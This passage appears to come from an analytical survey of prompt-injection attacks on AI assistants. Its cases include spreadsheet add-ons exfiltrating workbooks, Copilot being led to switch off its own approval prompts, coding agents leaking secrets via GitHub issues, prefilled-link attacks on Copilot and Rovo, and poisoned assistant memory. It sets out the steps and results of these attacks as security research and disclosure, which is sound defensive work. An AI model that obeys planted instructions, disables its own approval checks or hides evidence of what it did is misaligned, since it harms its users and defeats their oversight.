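PromptArmor's *CellShock* used this route against a private beta of Anthropic's Claude for Excel on 18 November 2025. The user copied industry statistics into a workbook that held a financial model. The statistics included blue text on a blue background that described the attacker's server as a tool for drawing charts. When the user asked for a visualisation, Claude requested permission to add one but didn't show the formula or the address in it. The user agreed, and the formula sent out a summary of the company's finances. In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the image had loaded, mistook the blank for an error and put a normal chart over it, which removed the visible evidence.

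Excel can warn users before a workbook contacts the internet, but no warning appeared because the user had created the workbook on her own computer. Anthropic then added its own warning. When PromptArmor retested the public beta on 24 November, the warning didn't always appear and could omit part of an address. The new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted the injection much better, but Sonnet 4.5, which users could still select, followed it. Anthropic's later version shows a red warning with the full formula, according to PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*. That report is mainly about the finance company Ramp's spreadsheet assistant, which inserted the same kind of formula without an approval step. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026, and Ramp fixed it on 16 March.

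In both cases the assistant could send out only what it had put into a formula, but ChatGPT for Google Sheets could run a program. The ChatGPT sidebar arrived in Excel and Google Sheets on 6 May 2026 (Android Authority, *Tired of creating and editing spreadsheets?*, 2026). Two days later PromptArmor reported a flaw in the Google version, which had more than 185,000 downloads by the time the findings were published on 25 May.

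PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes an attack that starts when a user asks ChatGPT to help combine a financial model with an imported data set containing planted white text. The text leads ChatGPT to run an external script with the permissions the user gave the add-on at installation. The script copies the financial model to the attacker's server, then searches it for links to other spreadsheets. It finds a link to a budget, copies that workbook and searches it for more links. In the demonstration, the script took 12 workbooks.

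The user had imported only one bad sheet, and the other workbooks contained no planted text. The script found the others through links that colleagues had added for convenience. Once the script was running, it didn't need the model to follow further instructions, so a single failure by the model was enough to affect all 12 workbooks.

The attack worked even when the add-on's setting to apply edits automatically was turned off, so the approval step evidently did not cover running scripts. The sidebar's stop button did not halt a running script. The same access let the script change cells, open a fake login window, or cover the ChatGPT sidebar with an attacker-controlled copy. Any prompts a user typed into the copy would go to the attacker.

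PromptArmor calls the user's request benign, but a reader who quoted it pointed out that she had told ChatGPT to follow a step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet. This weakens the demonstration a little, because she had given the sheet some authority, as the victim in the Copilot Cowork attack had done by uploading a skill. She still hadn't asked for her files to go to a stranger, and spreadsheets often contain instructions for updating them. But the test provides less evidence of what would happen if she had only asked ChatGPT to compare the figures.

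PromptArmor wrote that it had received only an automated reply from OpenAI, despite following up on 12 and 18 May. After publication, a member of OpenAI's security team said publicly that the company had missed the report in its disclosure process. He said OpenAI had removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script, the code that automates Google's office products, and that this should eliminate the risk to users of the add-on. OpenAI was also reconsidering how it isolated the feature and reviewing similar functions elsewhere.

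Removing the ability to write scripts is a stronger fix than another warning, because a misled model can't use a tool it doesn't have. The add-on's access may also have narrowed. Google's marketplace listing describes permission to manage spreadsheets in which the add-on is installed, which sounds narrower than the access PromptArmor's script had, but the listing doesn't show when that wording was added. PromptArmor had also complained that the documentation didn't explain the danger. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* doesn't mention prompt injection. It tells users to review formulas and changed cells, but reviewing changed cells afterwards would not have recovered the 12 workbooks.

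A fix of this kind applies to only one assistant, and the planted text stays in the file. OpenAI's change doesn't protect colleagues who open the same sheet with Google's Gemini or with Claude, which now also works in Sheets, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude just landed in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides*.

### When the shared file is itself a program

Prompt injection in notebooks is easy to confuse with ordinary malicious code. A notebook combines text, code and results in one file, and Google Colab lets people share notebooks much as they share documents. MITRE ATLAS includes a case study of a malicious notebook. PromptRiskDB's *Arbitrary Code Execution with Google Colab* lists the case as an exercise by Tony Piazza.

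The attacker writes a notebook with disguised harmful code and publishes it or shares it directly. The victim opens it and connects her Google Drive, perhaps to train a model on data stored there. A pop-up warns her that code in the notebook will be able to modify her files and advises her to review the code first. If she accepts and runs the notebook, the code can search her Drive for valuable files and give the attacker a way to download them. The permission also covers her contacts and her Google Photos data.

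The result resembles PromptArmor's spreadsheet attack, since one shared file exposes many private ones. But no language model reads anything. The user runs the code herself after a warning, and none of the eight techniques in the ATLAS record is prompt injection. She may not understand what she is agreeing to run, even if she follows the advice to review the code, because it can be hard to read or can download its harmful part later.

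A simple way to classify such cases is to ask whether the attack would work without the assistant. The malicious notebook would still work, but PromptArmor's imported sheet would be a harmless table with some white text in it. The attack using that sheet began with prompt injection and ended with code execution.

OffSeq's *Google Colab CLI opens runtimes to Claude Code and Codex* describes a command-line tool that lets coding agents run code on Colab's machines. An instruction in a notebook's text cell does nothing when a person runs the code around it, but it could lead an agent that reads the whole file to run a command. Rehberger had earlier tested Gemini in Colab and expected Google to add the notebook's content to the prompt, according to Embrace The Red. Google's office suite is getting similar abilities. Gemini in Apps Script, which writes, reviews and debugs automations, became generally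 available on 17 November 2026, according to GadgetBond's *Gemini in Apps Script is now generally available* (2026). The availability of these tools is not evidence that either has a flaw like the one in ChatGPT for Google Sheets.

An assistant could also help the attacker get the user's consent. Suppose a student receives a notebook with harmful code and asks her assistant whether it is safe to run. In a text cell, the attacker has instructed any assistant to describe the notebook as a harmless exercise, and hers does. She accepts the warning about Drive access and runs the code. The assistant didn't run anything, and the code would have worked without it, but the injection removed the doubt that might have stopped her. If the assistant ignored the text cell, she would get an honest review, though she could still run the notebook. Denying the notebook access to her Drive would protect those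 files whatever the assistant told her.

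## Repositories, code editors and code-review comments

The student in the last example ran the notebook herself, but a coding assistant could have run it for her. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor now run commands, install packages, edit files, use the network and push changes to shared projects on their own. Many developers also turn on auto-approval, which lets the assistant make tool calls without asking each time. The assistant then has all the developer's permissions, which may include access to company servers, and very little supervision.

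Most of the attacks on office assistants needed an indirect way to get data out, such as an image address or a new calendar event. Stealing data is much easier when the assistant can run commands, because a single command can read a file and send it to any server the machine can reach. Commands can also do other harm, such as installing malware. Unlike office assistants, coding assistants also often have their own settings in the folder they are editing, and they treat some files in that folder as standing instructions.

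### Four kinds of text in a project

A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Developers often copy repositories written by strangers, and most projects also rely on dependencies, which are packages of other people's code. Text from outsiders can affect an assistant as ordinary content, an instruction file or configuration, or through a connected tool.

Ordinary content includes source code, comments, README files and the documentation of dependencies, all of which an assistant reads for information. Even a file name can carry instructions, the security researcher Ari Marzouk warned in advice reported by The Hacker News. Material outside the repository can also carry them, if a developer asks the assistant to look at it. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) describes an attack called GhostJacking, in which the attacker puts instructions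 in a request that a website's firewall will block. The firewall logs the request, and an agent that later reviews the log follows the instructions. The attack succeeded against Claude Code 90 per cent of the time in a vendor-recommended configuration, and the attacker needed no access to the project.

Developers want the assistant to obey instruction files. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, several other agents look for AGENTS.md, and Cursor has rules files. Teams use them to record, for example, how to run the tests and which style to follow. The software typically adds the file to the context at the start of a session, even if the user has never opened it. An attacker who gets a line into one doesn't have to disguise it as the user's request. The uploaded skill gave PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork the same advantage. A model may still refuse a plainly harmful line, but it is unlikely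 to detect that an outsider wrote a plausible one, such as an instruction to run a certain script before each test. The people who approve changes to the file are better placed to catch that.

Ordinary software can carry out the instructions in configuration files without involving the model. A settings file might name the program that checks code for errors or give a command to run whenever a session starts. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, point out that developers rarely review such files as carefully as code because they think of them as metadata.

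An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an assistant, such as one for searching a company's Slack messages. When the assistant connects, the server sends a name and description for each tool, and the software puts these in the context to list the tools the model can call. Whoever runs the server writes the descriptions, and a user may never see them. In an attack researchers call tool poisoning, a description contains instructions, which can affect the model even if it never calls that tool.

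A product that followed OpenAI's layout for its gpt-oss models would put tool descriptions in the developer message, so a hostile description would start with more authority than the user's messages.

A server's owner can also change a tool's description after people have installed it, which researchers call a rug pull. Even a trustworthy server can be a risk, because its results may include text written by strangers, such as a Slack message from a public channel. Marzouk therefore advises developers to check where each tool gets its data, as well as whether they trust its maker. Many MCP servers run on the developer's own machine and start with a command stored in a configuration file, so an attacker who can change that file can choose what the machine runs.

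### How planted text switched off Copilot's approval prompts

In mid-2025 Johann Rehberger, who had earlier tested the AI features in Google Docs, noticed that GitHub Copilot's agent mode in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) could write files in an open project without asking. It saved each edit to disk before the user could review it. Rehberger looked for a file that the agent could change to give itself more power, and found that one setting in the project's settings file turned off every request for approval. Microsoft called the setting experimental but included it in the normal version of the editor.

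Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the attack he built from this:

1. An outsider plants text in something that Copilot will read. Rehberger used a source file because it was easiest to test, but a web page, a GitHub issue or a tool's response would also do.
2. The developer asks Copilot about the file, which activates the text.
3. Copilot follows the text and adds the setting to the project's settings file, creating the file if it doesn't exist.
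4. The setting takes effect immediately, and Copilot stops asking for approval.
5. Copilot runs a terminal command that the planted text asks for.

The demonstration opened the calculator, a traditional harmless way to prove that an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine. Rehberger also got Copilot to download malware that connected the machine to a server he controlled.

Copilot had an approval step for terminal commands, but nothing protected the file that controlled it. In most of the earlier cases, the user had already granted the permission needed at stage four of the five-stage attack. Here the model created that permission by complying at stage three, so even a developer who had left auto-approval off was exposed.

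Rehberger also hid the instructions in invisible characters. This worked several times but was unreliable, because the model often refused and VS Code usually displayed a warning about the characters. He describes a possible virus in which malware on one developer's machine would plant the same instructions in other projects and upload the changes for colleagues to download.

He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. Marzouk and Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had found the flaw independently. Its public record is the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), numbered CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft scored it 7.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and classified it as command injection, in which a program lets untrusted text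 alter a command. That classification describes the end of the attack better than its cause, which was that the agent could change its own approval setting. The record lists only Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to the fix in 17.14.12. VS Code is a separate product, so its users would find no version number to check.

Rehberger had warned Microsoft that other files posed similar risks. For example, the agent could write to a file of automated tasks or add a malicious MCP server. When developers use several agents in one project, one agent can also change another's list of permitted commands. In November 2025, Marzouk announced on X that he had bypassed the August fix and that Microsoft had released another fix, under CVE-2025-64660. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces his post.

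### A Slack message that started a program

Cursor, an AI code editor, had a similar flaw in the same summer. The Aim Labs researchers who had found EchoLeak called it CurXecute. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, explains that the flaw depended on the file listing a user's MCP servers. When a new server appeared in the file, Cursor immediately ran the command listed there to start it.

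The user in Abu's example had connected Cursor to Slack. An attacker posted a message in a public Slack channel, and Cursor fetched it through the Slack server. The message led the agent to improve the list of MCP servers by adding an entry that contained the attacker's command. Cursor showed the change to the user as a suggested edit, but it had already saved the change and run the command. Rejecting the edit was therefore too late, as it was in PromptArmor's attack on Notion AI.

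By Cursor's own account, the attack worked only if the project didn't already have its own MCP file. The CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), which lists the flaw as CVE-2025-54135 with a score of 8.6, explains that Cursor asked for approval before editing an existing dotfile (a type of file often used for settings) but not before creating one. Abu doesn't mention this condition, and he places the file in the user's home folder rather than in the project. The condition is not very reassuring, since a project that has never used MCP would meet it.

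Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers added a patch to the code the next day. Abu gives the fixed version as 1.3, but Cursor's advisory gives 1.3.9, which is the safer minimum.

### Editor features that an agent can trigger

These two attacks changed the assistant's own configuration to give it new powers. Marzouk studied what an agent could do through the editor it runs in. Over six months he found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and extensions, 24 of which had CVE identifiers when The Hacker News covered the work in late 2025. He called them IDEsaster, after "integrated development environment" (IDE), a code editor with other tools built in. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro.dev, GitHub Copilot, Zed.dev, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk said several of his attacks worked, with little change, on every AI editor he tested.

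One of them steals data through a feature that checks files for mistakes. JSON is a common format for structured data, and an editor can compare a JSON file with a schema that describes what the file should contain. The schema may be on the web. Planted text leads the agent to read a sensitive file and then write a JSON file that links to a schema on the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address. The editor sends the data to the attacker when it fetches the schema. This works like the image in EchoLeak, but here the editor makes the request, so limiting the agent's own network access might not prevent it. Cursor (CVE-2025-49150), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53097) and JetBrains Junie (CVE-2025-58335) received identifiers for this attack. GitHub Copilot and Kiro.dev were also affected but received none. For Claude Code, Anthropic responded with a security warning.

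Another attack uses the settings that tell an editor where to find a helper program, such as one that checks code for errors. The agent writes the attacker's code to a file and changes the setting to point to it, and the editor runs the file. The Hacker News lists this attack under CVE-2025-53773 for Copilot (the identifier already given to Rehberger's flaw), CVE-2025-54130 for Cursor, CVE-2025-53536 for Roo Code and CVE-2025-55012 for Zed.dev. A third version puts the settings in a workspace file, which stores the configuration for several folders at once. Its identifiers are CVE-2025-64660 for Copilot, CVE-2025-61590 for Cursor and CVE-2025-58372 for Roo Code. Both attacks on settings require the agent to write files without approval, which it could do by default inside the project.

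Marzouk argues that companies adding AI to an editor "effectively ignore the base software" when they consider threats, because its features have been around for years. Once an agent can trigger those features, he says, an attacker can use them to steal data or run code. The security specialist Jacob Krell agreed, telling ReversingLabs, a software security company, that features that were safe when people operated them become unsafe when agents can use them on their own.

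The same attacks worked on products from competing companies, which supports Marzouk. But "safe" overstates how secure the old features were, because a settings file that names a program to run was always dangerous if a stranger had written it. This is why VS Code introduced workspace trust, a record that the user has declared a folder safe, before coding agents were common. Agents create a new problem because they can change the file after the user has trusted the folder. Even if the folder was safe at that point, a message that arrives through Slack a week later can cause the agent to make it unsafe.

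The history of the fixes also suggests that protecting individual files is not enough. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* describes CVE-2025-61590, the workspace-file flaw in Cursor, as a way around the fix for CVE-2025-54130. The workspace-file flaw affected versions up to 1.6, and Cursor fixed it in 1.7. Microsoft had to make a similar second fix to Copilot. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025), the protection for sensitive files in Cursor's command-line agent failed on file systems that ignore letter case, which allowed planted text to change those files and run code. That flaw scored 7.1, and as of 3 October 2025 Cursor had written a fix but not released it.

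Rehberger would prefer an agent that can't change any file until a person approves the edit. That would cover files nobody had thought to protect, but the agent would have to ask the developer for approval much more often.

### Commands that ran before the trust question

When a user starts Claude Code, Anthropic's terminal-based coding assistant, in an unfamiliar folder, it first asks whether she trusts the files there. Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, found three ways for a malicious repository to get around this question or exploit the answer. All three used configuration files in the repository, so anyone who could change the project could add the attack.

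The researchers started with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points, for example to format code after each edit. They added a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. The trust question mentioned running files "with your permission", and Claude Code normally asked before each command, so they expected it to ask again before running the hook. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they accepted. Anthropic completed a fix, a clearer warning, on 26 August 2025.

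The new warning also said that starting the project's MCP servers might run commands. Donenfeld and Vanunu then looked for a way to run one without the user's consent. Claude Code had settings that let a team approve its MCP servers in advance, so that new members didn't have to set them up. A repository could supply those settings too. When it did, the attacker's command ran immediately and opened the calculator on top of the unanswered trust question.

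GCVE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) describes CVE-2025-59536, a flaw that could allow command execution when a user started Claude Code in an untrusted folder, even if the user hadn't agreed to anything. The vendor's advisory gives it a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7. Check Point reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. Versions 1.0.111 and later wait for the user's approval.

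The last of the three flaws, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's API key rather than running a command on their machine. A project file could change the address Claude Code used for its requests to Anthropic, and the program made several requests before the user had answered the trust question. Each request included the API key, so an attacker who supplied the address received the key. The attacker could then run up charges on the user's account and reach files that colleagues had uploaded to the same workspace in Anthropic's developer service. The service didn't allow anyone to download uploaded files, but the researchers used a stolen key to ask Claude for a copy and downloaded that. Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later by holding back all requests until the user answers yes to the trust question.

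In May 2026 another security company, Adversa AI, argued in *TrustFall* that Anthropic had fixed only part of the problem. According to the company, MCP servers no longer started before the trust question appeared, but a repository could still approve its own servers in advance. The question had also become less informative, because it no longer warned, as it had before version 2.1, that the project's MCP file could run code. Adversa sells security testing for AI systems, but its complaint about the wording is reasonable, because users can't consent to a risk that the question doesn't describe.

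### Issues and pull requests that start an agent

The attacks on code editors all required a developer to open a project or ask for something. But on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, an outsider can often start the assistant. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a public project to report a bug, or submit a proposed set of changes, called a pull request. GitHub Actions can respond to either event by running an automated job on a temporary machine called a runner. Some projects now use these jobs to have an AI agent label new issues, look for duplicates or review code.

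The job often holds secrets, such as an API key for the model and a token that lets the agent make changes on GitHub. By opening an issue, an outsider can both plant the text and trigger the job that reads it, without anyone on the project having to act. GMO Flatt Security, a company that examined Claude Code's GitHub Action, gives the example of a job that checks new issues for duplicates. Unless the developer specifies another token, the job uses one from Anthropic's GitHub app, whose default permissions GMO Flatt Security calls powerful and a security risk. Checking for duplicates requires little more than reading the issues, so the job has most of these permissions only for convenience.

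The security company Aikido described this kind of weakness in late 2025 under the name PromptPwnd. Its researcher Rein Daelman told The Hacker News that any repository using AI to sort issues, label pull requests, suggest code or reply automatically was at risk. In April 2026 Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, demonstrated the weakness in agents from three major vendors. They called the attack Comment and Control, a pun on the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct malware.

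The researchers attacked Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities, through the title of a pull request. SecurityWeek reported that the title made the agent run commands and extract credentials, which it then revealed as a security finding or in the job's log. The researchers also used an issue and its comments to get a full API key from Google's Gemini CLI Action, and they got GitHub Copilot Agent to leak credentials. SecurityWeek's account shows that they adapted the attack to each product, although OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* gives the impression that one piece of text worked on all three.

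ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's description of the attack, in which the instructions arrive through GitHub and the stolen credentials leave the same way. This resembles Miggo's attack on Gemini, where the data never left Google Calendar. A firewall that blocks connections to unknown servers doesn't stop the agent from publishing the credentials in a comment, because writing comments is part of its job.

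GitHub provides some protection by default. Outsiders normally submit pull requests from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository, and OODA Loop notes that GitHub Actions doesn't normally give secrets to jobs started this way. Such a job receives them only if the project chooses a different trigger. This restriction limits who can use the pull-request version of the attack, but it doesn't protect agents that respond to issues and comments, because those don't come from forks.

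Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid the researchers rewards, but none issued a CVE identifier or a public advisory, according to Claw Times, which cites reporting by The Register. Many companies find outdated software by comparing the versions they use with CVE records. Without a record, those checks would not alert a project still running a vulnerable version.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented tests of agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own repositories, with default configurations. This meant the vendors couldn't blame customers for misconfiguring the agents, according to Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single issue from an untrusted person was enough to start each attack.

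SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that hidden instructions in an issue could make Claude Code run code on the runner, which exposed API tokens and allowed changes to the repository. A later flaw let an attacker steal data by encoding it in requests to a repository they controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Claude Code's network rules allowed connections to the whole domain, although anyone can open an account there. Microsoft's browser policy had similarly allowed connections to the Teams service that EchoLeak used.

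Google's Gemini CLI had a flaw (CVE-2026-12537) with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. It let an attacker obtain credentials from the environment of the parent process, the program that had started the agent. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* reports that Gemini CLI also ran code before its sandbox, the isolated area meant to contain it, had started. CVE-2026-54316 appears to be the identifier for a flaw in Claude Code.

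OpenAI's Codex had a weakness in a job that ran an agent more than once to find duplicate issues. Planted text could lead the agent to create a file of instructions during one run, and an agent in the next run would follow them. An attacker without permission to add an instruction file to the repository could therefore get an agent to write one.

Anthropic and Google patched their products. According to ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026), the fix for Codex was a change to the job itself rather than a product update. A project that had copied OpenAI's job would therefore have to change its own copy. PointGuard AI reports that nobody had confirmed widespread use of these attacks when Novee disclosed them.

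An attack on a popular project can also reach people who have never used an AI agent. Antunovic's *The Gemini CLI CVSS 10 Attack* describes how researchers at Pillar Security started with a public issue and gained the ability to push code to the main branch of Gemini CLI's own repository. Projects normally build releases from the main branch, so a malicious change there could spread to everyone who installed the next release. That flaw also had a CVSS score of 10.0, and Google patched it in version 0.39.1, released on 24 April 2026.

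### Which of these are prompt injection?

For coding tools, a better test for prompt injection is whether the attack would still work if the model ignored everything the attacker had written. The attack behind CVE-2025-59536 would have, because it needed Claude Code but did not need Claude, the model inside it, to read the attacker's text. Asking whether an attack would work without an assistant was enough to classify the malicious Colab notebook, but it misses this distinction between the tool and the model.

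Several flaws in coding tools that sound like prompt injection would work without it. One is MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136), which let an attacker replace an MCP configuration in Cursor after a colleague had approved a harmless version. Cursor still treated the replacement as approved. BeyondMachines' *Cursor IDE vulnerability enables persistent code execution through AI plugin trust bypass* gives the flaw's severity score as 7.2 and the fixed version as Cursor 1.3. OpenAI's Codex CLI had a comparable flaw, CVE-2025-61260. The Hacker News reported that the program ran the MCP commands in a project's configuration at startup without asking the user.

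Codex also had a flaw involving the names of branches, which are separate lines of work within a repository. LucidShark's *When a Git Branch Name Becomes a Weapon* explains that an attacker could use a specially named branch to steal a developer's GitHub access token. This was ordinary command injection, which is similar to SQL injection and has the same kind of reliable fix. OpenAI patched it on 5 February 2026.

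| Flaw | Would it work if the model ignored the planted text? | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773, Copilot | No | The agent could change its own approval setting |
| CVE-2025-54135 (CurXecute), Cursor | No | A new MCP server started before the user approved it |
| CVE-2025-61590, Cursor | No | The agent could write settings to an unprotected workspace file |
| CVE-2025-54136 (MCPoison), Cursor | Yes | An old approval covered a changed command |
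| CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code | Yes | Approval in the project's files took effect before the trust question |
| CVE-2026-21852, Claude Code | Yes | The program sent the API key before the trust question |
| Comment and Control, three agents | No | The agents had secrets and could publish them |
| Novee's Codex finding | No | One run could leave instructions for the next |

The Gemini CLI flaw that Novee reported is harder to classify. The attack began with a planted issue, but the sandbox started after the code it was meant to contain, which is an ordinary software fault. PointGuard AI, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, makes a similar point about Novee's findings as a whole, which involved sandboxing and validation failures as well as a misled model.

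If an attack needs both a misled model and an ordinary software flaw, fixing either one stops it. Vendors usually fix the software flaw because they know how. Cursor's advisory on CurXecute, quoted by SecurityWeek, describes the injection as "a separate prompt injection vulnerability" that an attacker could combine with the flaw. After the patch, a Slack message could no longer start a program by that route, but it could still mislead the model. This is partly why Marzouk could find another file to use after Microsoft's August fix.

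Comment and Control is closest to pure injection because the agents' jobs required them to read comments, use credentials and post replies. Removing any of these abilities is harder than protecting a settings file, but a vendor can avoid giving all three to the same agent.

Meged's explanation of his findings applies to both groups. He says a product marks something as safe at one stage, and a later component relies on that decision to act with more authority than it justified. In MCPoison, a colleague's approval of one command also allowed a different command to run. In Codex, text from an outsider's bug report in one run became an agent's own file in the next. Only the Codex mistake involved a language model, so a model that resisted every injection would not prevent the MCPoison one.

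The difference also affects how a developer should check a stranger's repository. With early versions of Claude Code, starting the program in the repository's folder was enough to run an attacker's command, so a developer could trigger it just by opening the assistant to ask whether the project was safe. This was true even if the model resisted injection and could give a useful answer about the source code. Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend inspecting the configuration folders before opening the project in any tool that might act on them.

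## Prefilled links, stored memory, notifications and rendered replies

An attacker can reach the user of an ordinary chat assistant with a link that opens the assistant and fills in a message for her. This is easier than reaching a developer through a stranger's repository, which can't affect the developer's machine until she downloads it.

### Links that write the user's message

Many assistants accept a prompt in a web address. The prompt sits in a parameter, a labelled piece of text that the site copies into the message box when the page loads. Microsoft lists Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok among the assistants that accept such links. The feature has legitimate uses, such as bookmarking a daily question or giving a website's readers a button that has their own assistant summarise the page.

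On some sites, a prefilled prompt also runs without the user pressing Enter, so whoever wrote the link has written her message. This gives the text more authority than an injection in an email would have. In OpenAI's gpt-oss format, the email would count as tool output, while the prefilled text would naturally go in as a user message. Training a model to distrust instructions in tool output doesn't help, because nothing in the context distinguishes a prefilled message from a typed one. The software around the model can detect that the text came from a link, so it can leave the prompt for the user to read and send herself.

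*Reprompt* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes an attack that used a prefilled link against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim clicks the link, which goes to Microsoft's real site, and Copilot runs the prompt in her signed-in session. The prompt leads Copilot to put personal information into a web address and fetch that address, which sends the information to the attacker's server. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from such addresses, but only on the first request. When the researchers had Copilot twice fetch an address containing a test phrase, it removed the phrase the first time and sent it the second.

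The attacker's server could then reply with more instructions. In the demonstration, the attacker used successive replies to request the user's location, what Copilot had learned about her and a summary of her last conversation. One prefilled prompt led to a series of indirect injections, each from a page Copilot had fetched. Inspecting the original link would not have shown what the attacker took, and closing the Copilot tab didn't stop the theft.

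*Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (Underhill, 2026) reported on 14 January that Microsoft had patched the Reprompt flaw. By then, Varonis had told Microsoft about another flaw in the same product. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the usual parameter only fills in the message box, and a second, undocumented parameter makes the prompt run. The researchers learned of the second parameter by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run on its own.

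The two accounts aren't quite consistent, since Varonis had written in January that the first parameter was enough to run a prompt. Microsoft may have changed Copilot between the tests, but Varonis doesn't explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters because a user who has to press Enter has a chance to notice a strange request.

In the CoSnitch attack, the prompt could also make Copilot search accounts that the user had connected to it, such as Gmail and Google Drive. One test retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. United Nations University lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301, with a CVSS score of 8.8.

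Atlassian's workplace assistant, Rovo, had the same weakness and was easier to exploit. Rovo searches a company's project records, documents and connected services such as Slack, and it includes a research agent that can browse the web. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that one click was usually enough to make Rovo retrieve sensitive data, without the repeated request that Reprompt had needed, and that the research agent provided a way to send the data out. If the link left the organisation's ID blank, Atlassian filled in the user's own, so an attacker could have sent the same link to people at many companies. Atlassian has fixed the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, which covered its publication on 7 August 2026.

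### SearchLeak's one injection and two web flaws

Reprompt didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version companies buy. A few months later Varonis found a way to attack that version through its search page. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes a chain of three weaknesses, only the first of which involves the model:

1. The search page accepted search terms in a link, but Copilot also followed instructions there. Taler's example has Copilot find an email and write its title into the address of an image.
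2. The page turned each finished reply into plain text, so that the browser would not act on any code in it. But it displayed the reply while Copilot was still writing, and the browser requested the image before the safeguard took effect. Programmers call this a race condition.
3. The page could load images only from approved sites, which included Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address in the request, so Bing's server contacted the attacker's server and passed on the email title. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request for them.

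Taler writes that the attack needed all three weaknesses, but fixing some of them would do more than fixing others to prevent different attacks. Fixing the race condition would also protect users when the instructions arrive by email, as they did in EchoLeak. If Microsoft only stopped Copilot from following instructions in links, another injection could still exploit both web flaws. Taler says Microsoft has patched SearchLeak but doesn't say which of the three weaknesses it fixed. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical.

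Some email titles contain login codes, which Taler argues an attacker could use to take over other accounts. That is plausible, but such codes usually expire quickly, so the attacker would have to time the login attempt to match the victim's click.

### Instructions that return in later sessions

Most of these attacks end with the conversation, but many assistants also have a memory. When a user mentions that she prefers short answers, the assistant can save this to her account, and the software adds her saved facts to the context of later conversations. If planted text gets the assistant to save something, the software adds that too, and the model is likely to treat it as one of her preferences. The attacker needs to succeed only once and can then delete the original page.

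In Varonis's CoSnitch research, a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions. Copilot wrote a normal-looking summary and also saved the attacker's text to memory. In one example, the saved text stated that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. Changing her password would not have removed the entry, because it was tied to her account rather than to one session. Varonis calls the change permanent, but she could delete it in Copilot's settings if she thought to look there. This attack also required her to ask for a summary, so Varonis's "one click" label fits the prefilled link better than the web page.

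In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were already trying to plant memories, mostly through prefilled links. Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including one company that sold security products. Typically, a button labelled "Summarize with AI" carried a prompt to summarize the page and then remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of advertising for the assistant to store.

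Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a package called CiteMET that supplies ready-made code for the buttons. It found no criminals behind the prompts, but they still count as prompt injection because a reader who clicks for a summary hasn't asked her assistant to favour the site in later conversations.

In this study, Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked the buttons, how often an assistant saved the entry, or whether any later recommendation changed. Its example of a successful attempt uses a fictional website, and its examples of harm, such as a small business ruined by bad investment advice, are hypothetical. Microsoft also says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

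The figures also don't show how common the practice is. The researchers looked at links in email, while most of these buttons appear on web pages, and Microsoft doesn't say how many links they reviewed in total. Microsoft says every prompt contained a phrase such as "remember" or "as a trusted source", but the searches it recommends to other security teams look for those kinds of words. If its researchers found their examples the same way, they would have missed prompts with different wording, so the pattern would be weak evidence of how such prompts are usually written.

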